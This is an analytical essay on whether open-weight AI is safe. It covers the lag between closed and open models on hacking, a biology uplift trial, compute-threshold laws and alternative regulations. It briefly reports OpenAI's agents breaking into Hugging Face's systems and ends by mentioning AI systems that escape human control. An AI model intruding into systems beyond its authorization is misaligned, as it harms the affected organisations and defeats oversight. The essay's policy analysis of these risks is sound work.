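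The same arithmetic applies to benefits. If each of 10,000 people has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding an important safety flaw, there is a 63% chance that at least one will. So whether having more builders is good or bad overall depends on how much good or harm a single person can do. If one person misses a discovery, someone else may make it later, but a disaster may be impossible to undo.

### Scott Alexander's case against openness

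Elon Musk and Sam Altman announced OpenAI in December 2015 as a non-profit organisation that would make its work available to everyone. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander objected in *Should AI Be Open?*, an essay on his blog Slate Star Codex. He imagined people in 1920 who feared that one country would monopolise atomic weapons, so they sent every household instructions for building a bomb from car parts. Anyone who made a mistake would blow up a hemisphere, and somebody did so within a week.

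His argument about AI has four steps:

1. A developer who skips safety testing can finish a powerful AI sooner than one who tests carefully.
2. In a fair race, the careless developer therefore wins.
3. Careful developers could still win if the best researchers joined them and gave them a large lead.
4. If they publish their work, a careless developer can download it, skip the remaining tests and overtake them.

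In Alexander's view, openness lets the most careless person in the world decide how fast AI develops. He called this person Dr Amoral, someone who wants to finish first and doesn't think about the dangers. Dr Amoral worried him more than the case people usually asked about, in which a villain, Dr Evil, gets hold of advanced AI.

Alexander's argument depends mostly on two assumptions. One is that AI might improve from well below human ability to far above it very quickly, leaving little time to correct mistakes. The other is that powerful AI is hard to control, even for someone who means well. He accepted that OpenAI's plan would make more sense if progress were slow and control easy, because the main question would then be who owned the systems.

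In Alexander's story, Dr Amoral runs the published design on a supercomputer he already has. A hobbyist could take his place only if the hardware were cheap, or if the developer had released a finished model rather than the plans. The essay is therefore a stronger argument against sharing powerful work with careless companies than against sharing it with hobbyists. Alexander was worried about competing teams that were already rushing ahead.

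### Is concentrating AI safer?

Altman had already answered part of this objection in an interview that Alexander quotes. He thought most people were good and that their many AI systems would work together to stop the occasional bad actor. He thought a single system far more powerful than the rest would be worse, because nothing could counteract it if it failed or a bad actor gained control of it.

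Alexander replied that governments can break up monopolies, as the United States had threatened to do with Microsoft, and that even a world ruled by Google would be far better than human extinction. But his first reply depends on a government that notices the problem in time and doesn't want the same power for itself. In his second, he compares how bad the outcomes are but not how likely. If openness adds a tiny risk of extinction but removes a much larger risk of permanent tyranny, the choice is less obvious than he suggests.

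Altman's argument also has a gap, because good people can stop bad ones only if defence is possible at the time. Most people don't make deepfakes of strangers, but their good behaviour didn't protect the women depicted on Civitai. Many well-meaning users with good tools might be much more effective in other areas, such as finding and fixing software faults.

In his 2017 paper *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, Bostrom thought the short-term effects of openness were mostly good, but that sharing source code and research could make competition closer around the time advanced AI arrived. Any developer that slowed down for safety might then be unable to win. He was more supportive of openness about safety methods and goals, which has fewer of these disadvantages.

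Openness also helps outsiders find faults. Linåker and colleagues give the example of "glitch tokens", unusual pieces of text that reliably make a language model fail. Two researchers traced many of these failures to text that had hardly appeared in training. A developer at Ai2, a non-profit institute that publishes its training data, said this research had helped Ai2 improve its own models. Outsiders can test such an explanation much more easily when they can see the data as well as the weights, so releasing the weights alone provides only part of this benefit.

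Keeping AI inside a few companies doesn't guarantee that the people in charge will be careful. Companies may take risks to earn revenue or to release a model before a competitor, and their large budgets let them run experiments that no hobbyist could. For example, if a company tested the hacking abilities of 1,000 AI agents and a mistake in the set-up let them reach the internet, the agents might attack a real website without anyone at the company intending it.

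A hobbyist could make the same kind of mistake, but probably on a much smaller scale. At the earlier estimate of $10 an hour for each of Sumner's agents, running 1,000 of them for a day would cost $240,000.

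## What does wider access mean for dangerous capabilities and for regulation?

A dangerous capability usually becomes widely available only after a few leading developers have had it for a while, which gives everyone else a chance to prepare. For hacking, that delay was about four to seven months in 2026. Laws that apply above a fixed amount of training compute do little to lengthen it, because better methods keep reducing the compute needed for a given capability. These laws also don't cover hobbyists, whose training runs are thousands of times too small to qualify. Companies that release model weights are easier to regulate, but only where a government has authority over them, so better defences have to provide much of the protection.

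### Time to prepare

*Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (Toner, 2025) describes an "adaptation buffer", a period that begins once people can clearly foresee what bad actors will soon be able to do with AI and ends when that capability is widely available.

Toner distinguishes watching the best models from controlling a fixed capability. A government can track how close developers are to human-level AI by watching the few largest training runs, but to stop anyone from using AI to hack the power grid, it has to control an ability that gets cheaper to reproduce every year. Toner imagines a world in which a nuclear weapon needs less and less uranium. Inspectors would at first only have to watch the large enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a big enough plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium. According to the Knight First Amendment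 Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, real nuclear controls have been very costly but at least somewhat enforceable, because weapons depend on enriched uranium, which is a physical bottleneck.

What can people do in the meantime? Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, follow a harm from the development of a capability, through its spread and its use, to the first damage and the wider consequences. Most AI policy tries to change which capabilities developers create or who can get them. Adaptation takes both as given and works on the later stages. Suppose a criminal uses a language model to write emails that trick a company's staff into revealing passwords. The company and the government have three kinds of response:

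- **Avoidance** makes the attack harder or less attractive. The company can hide its employees' contact details, and the government can make punishment more likely.
- **Defence** makes the attack less likely to succeed. The company can train its staff to spot such emails and let very few of them open sensitive files.
- **Remedy** limits the consequences of a successful attack. The company can keep false documents among the real ones, so that whoever buys the stolen files can't rely on them.

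Toner suggests measures on a national scale, including helping the operators of power and water systems improve their security, screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment and planning how to recover from a major attack. She says she isn't an expert in either field and offers these only as a sketch.

Governments and companies can also lengthen the buffer. Testing models for dangerous abilities gives earlier warning, and keeping the most capable models private for a while delays the spread of those abilities. Toner supports modest delays of this kind but thinks that trying to stop a capability from ever spreading would be ineffective and very invasive.

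The buffer could also disappear suddenly. If someone discovers a technique that makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, there will be no period of private access to learn from.

### How long is the buffer for hacking?

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute in July 2026, compares two open-weight models with closed models released before them. On 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. On a simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. DeepSeek's V4-Pro was five months behind on the short tasks but further behind on the simulated attack.

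Open-weight models released between January and September 2025 had been 6 to 10 months behind, so the lag in hacking ability has shortened. AISI treats the simulated attack as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has far fewer simulations than tasks. A model may also stall in the simulation because it can't keep to a long plan rather than because it is bad at hacking.

AISI warns against applying its result to other capabilities. Findings from CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, support this caution. GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from February 2026 on hacking, but overall it matched only one from December 2025.

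### From Mythos to GLM-5.3

One buffer between restricted and public access to advanced hacking capabilities lasted from April to August 2026. In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could find software flaws and build complete attacks on its own. Anthropic gave access only to trusted defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). In mid-August, Z.ai warned that its new model, GLM-5.3, was so good at hacking that it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it strengthened its safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The weights then became public, a little under five months after Anthropic's announcement.

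Anthropic, where Fasano and colleagues work, sells closed models and competes with Z.ai, so it has an interest in presenting open-weight models as dangerous. Its test results still suggest that GLM-5.3 and Mythos are close. GLM-5.3 produced a working attack in 12% of attempts and Mythos in 14%, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. The article also reports a US government estimate that GLM-5.3 was about four months behind the leading American systems. Barry estimates a longer lag in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The estimates use different tests, but all of them give defenders less than a year.

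Anyone who downloads a model can remove its safeguards, and the developer can't recall the copies. Once a downloadable model has a dangerous capability, the buffer before wider access to that capability can't be restored.

In December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had broken into a simulated company network with much stronger security. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards but had not deliberately left any way into the network. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind, people will be able to download something comparable between January and April 2027, and nearly three months of that buffer had passed by the time AISI published its result. The lag could be longer this time, because AISI's July comparison doesn't show whether open-weight developers can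 reproduce the large improvements closed models have made since April.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre responded by advising organisations to repair known flaws within hours rather than days, disconnect systems that don't need the internet, retire old software that they can no longer update, and test their backups (Infosecurity Magazine, *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*). An official at the centre said none of this advice was new, only more urgent. But most of it can't be done quickly. A hospital that depends on old equipment, for example, may need years to replace it.

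### What happened after the release?

The release of GLM-5.3 put serious attacks within reach of individuals, though it didn't cause a collapse. In October 2026, *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reported that GLM-5.3 had built a working attack on the Firefox browser with $1,000 worth of compute. Once a user visited a malicious website, the attacker could read files on their computer. The model worked from fixes that Mozilla, Firefox's developer, had published but not yet delivered to users. Finding and fixing more flaws can therefore briefly help attackers, unless developers also deliver the fixes faster.

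Many hobbyists could afford $1,000, but they would still have to get victims to visit the website, as Lambert (2026) points out in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*. A few weeks earlier, Lambert had argued that the world would have been more or less fine even if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos as an open-weight model in April. When he made that argument, GLM-5.3 had been available for over a month, and he saw little public evidence of unusual harm.

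So many critical flaws came to light in October that people called the month "Black October". Lambert mostly kept his view but was less comfortable with it. He now expected an expensive and turbulent period in which the software industry would have to change how it works. Much of the evidence from October is about the discovery of flaws, sometimes by defenders, so it doesn't show how much damage open-weight models caused.

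Defenders can use open-weight models too. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. A critic quoted in the article replies that a criminal gang can change its tactics in a week, while a hospital can't. Both points could be right, since a technology company with skilled engineers can start using a new model much sooner than most organisations that need protecting.

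### Why access doesn't always give people the ability to act

Making a biological weapon, unlike hacking, requires practical laboratory skill. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether language models could make up for a lack of that skill. They recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience and gave them five tasks, such as measuring small volumes of liquid and growing cells. Together, the tasks resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

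Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 77 people to use the leading models of mid-2025 and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models' safety filters were off. Everyone had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory, with safety training but no technical instruction. The study mainly measured how many people completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%).

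The models may still have helped. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% with models and 19% without, but so few people succeeded that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. When they combined results from all five tasks after the trial, they estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. People with models also got further through the tasks, and those who succeeded at growing cells did so about six days sooner.

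Part of the difficulty was getting good advice and recognising it. Models often recommended the wrong materials, and a novice may not know enough to notice. Two-fifths of the people with models never uploaded a photograph of their work. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because videos show how to do manual tasks.

These results affect how we should count the people able to cause a disaster, which is the number used in the previous section's formula. Suppose 10,000 people can download a model, but only one in 20 could carry out the laboratory work without it. If each of those 500 capable people has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing the harm, the chance that at least one does is 4.9%. If models make people 1.4 times as likely to succeed, the number of capable people rises to 700 and the chance to 6.8%. That is a real increase, but the chance is still far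 below the 63% we would get by counting everyone who can download the model.

A real attacker would face obstacles that the volunteers didn't, such as setting up a laboratory and obtaining materials. But the models in the trial are now old, and people are getting better at using AI models. Hong and colleagues say their results don't estimate the worst case. The trial is therefore good evidence that a high score on a biology test doesn't translate directly into practical ability, but much weaker evidence about what a novice could do with a model from late 2026.

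### Rules triggered by training compute

Regulators can't easily measure how dangerous a model will be before a developer trains it, but the developer knows roughly how much compute the training will use. Several laws therefore use that estimate as a starting point.

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer then has to notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The developer can argue that its model doesn't pose such a risk, and the Commission can apply the same rules to models below the threshold.

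California's SB 53, a 2025 transparency law for advanced AI, applies to developers who train a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, including later fine-tuning. They must publish information about their models and report serious safety incidents. Those with yearly revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

To see what the EU's threshold means in money, take an H100 doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, as before, which is about 40% of its top speed. The time needed is

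10²⁵ / (4 × 10¹⁴ × 3,600) = 6.9 million hours.

At $3 an hour, the price used in earlier sections, enough compute to reach the EU's threshold costs about $21 million, and a hobbyist with $10,000 can afford about 1/2,000 of it. At $2 an hour, the same compute would cost $14 million.

Under the European Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third as much compute as the original training. For a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP, a third of that compute costs $7 million. Fine-tuning s1, the $21 reasoning model, took about 10¹⁹ FLOP, so a hobbyist can change a model's behaviour considerably and stay far below the limit.

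### How a capability falls below the threshold

Hobbyists could eventually reach the threshold as chips get cheaper. If price-performance improves by 30% a year and nothing else changes, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP will cost $10,000 in about 29 years. At the 49% a year that Epoch AI measured for recent chips, this will take 19 years.

By then, matching a model that takes 10²⁵ FLOP to train today will require less compute. If better methods reduce the compute required sixfold a year, it will fall to 10²³ FLOP after 2.6 years. At the more usual threefold rate, this will take 4.2 years. The table shows how much compute such a model will require by the time a hobbyist can afford to train it.

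| Yearly improvement | Years until the capability costs $10,000 | Compute needed by then |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware 1.3×, methods unchanged | 29 | 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Hardware 1.3×, methods 3× | 5.6 | 2.1 × 10²² FLOP |
| Hardware 1.3×, methods 6× | 3.7 | 1.3 × 10²² FLOP |

At either rate of progress in methods, the hobbyist's training run will be several hundred times too small for the law to apply, but the model will be as capable as one the law covers now.

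Companies are already training capable models below the EU's compute threshold. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, which nearly matched GPT-5, is probably one of them, at an estimated 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Epoch AI's speculative estimate for GPT-5 is about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above the EU's threshold but below California's.

Compute thresholds are still useful. The largest training runs will probably produce new capabilities first, so testing and reporting by their developers can give earlier warning of what will later become widely available. In Toner's terms, this lengthens the buffer by starting it earlier. But the threshold no longer helps once the capability has become cheap.

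### What could regulators use instead?

Regulators can set the threshold lower, or they can look at something other than training compute. The options differ mainly in whom they reach.

| Approach | Whom it reaches | Is a hobbyist among them? |
|---|---|---|
| Lower compute threshold | Smaller companies and universities, then individuals | Only if the EU's threshold falls about 2,000-fold |
| Revenue or spending test | Large companies | No |
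| Duties on releasing weights | Developers of open-weight models | Only if they publish a model that the rule covers |
| Checks by cloud providers | People who rent many chips | Only if the checks include small rentals |
| Stronger defences | Organisations and people who might be attacked | As someone to protect, like everybody else |

The argument for lowering the threshold is that it would keep up with better methods. If those methods cut the compute needed for a given capability threefold a year, a regulator would have to lower the threshold at the same rate to keep covering that capability. The threshold would fall from 10²⁵ FLOP to what $10,000 buys today in about seven years, and the number of developers to supervise would grow quickly. By 2024, 29 organisations had already trained 56 models with more compute than GPT-3, according to figures cited by Bernardi and colleagues. They think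 rules tied to a fixed level of capability could one day apply to individual citizens, which would be impractical and undesirable.

A threshold that covers only one dangerous field would affect fewer people. In 2023, a US executive order set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP for most models but only 10²³ for those trained mainly on biological sequence data. At $3 per GPU-hour, 10²³ FLOP costs about $210,000, which is well beyond most hobbyists but within reach of a university laboratory. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

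A revenue test avoids the problem of falling costs, because a company's revenue doesn't shrink when its models become cheaper to train. California's $500 million test also spares hobbyists and universities the paperwork. Illinois's SB 315 also bases its rule on a developer's finances. But a revenue test can miss a new company that trains a powerful model before it has customers, or a person with no revenue who misuses one.

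A spending test would cover the well-funded start-up, but the spending needed to reach a given capability falls over time, just as the compute does. SB 1047, an earlier Californian bill, combined spending and compute tests, covering models that took more than 10²⁶ FLOP and cost over $100 million to train. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024, partly because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. That objection applies to most tests based on size.

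Releasing a model's weights ends the buffer, so a regulator could require developers to test the model for dangerous capabilities first, and to delay the release if defenders need more time. One developer's decision determines what thousands of hobbyists can download, so the regulator would not need to watch the hobbyists. Z.ai's voluntary delay shows that a developer can postpone a release, though two weeks is short compared with a buffer of several months.

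Such duties would also have drawbacks. AISI notes that open-weight models let people keep their data private, adapt a model to their own work and carry out some kinds of safety research. A delay would affect these uses as well as harmful ones. And one developer in a country without the rule can still release an equally capable model, which is another case of the unilateralist's curse. The EU exempts some open-weight models from part of its paperwork, but not those it treats as a systemic risk. Developers of open models can't correct a mistake after release, but a voluntary White House framework for testing advanced models left out open ones as of August 2026, according to The Next Web.

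Cloud providers could check who their customers are and report unusually large training runs. The US Commerce Department proposed rules of this kind for foreign customers in 2024. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP would need about 2,900 H100s running for 100 days, which a provider would easily notice. A hobbyist who rents eight chips for two weeks looks like any other small customer, and one who runs a model on a gaming PC has no provider. To find either of them, a government would have to inspect ordinary rentals and home computers. Toner similarly says that export controls on chips can limit who builds a world-class cluster but can't stop somebody from putting eight GPUs in a basement.

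Stronger defences work even if nobody finds the attacker. Repairing a flaw in a browser protects it from attacks on that flaw by hobbyists, criminal gangs and foreign governments, whichever model they use. The International Center for Law & Economics' *You Can't Export Control the Future* argues that as models spread, making systems harder to attack matters more than denying people compute. Stronger defences also let well-meaning hobbyists keep using open-weight models.

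However, hospitals, water companies and small businesses have to pay for the defences, often with little money and few security specialists, while the people who release a dangerous model don't. Some harms are also hard to defend against no matter how much is spent, as the women depicted in deepfakes found. Toner thinks preparation might fail if AI advances so fast that several new threats arrive within a few years, and she doesn't expect it to work against AI systems that escape human control.
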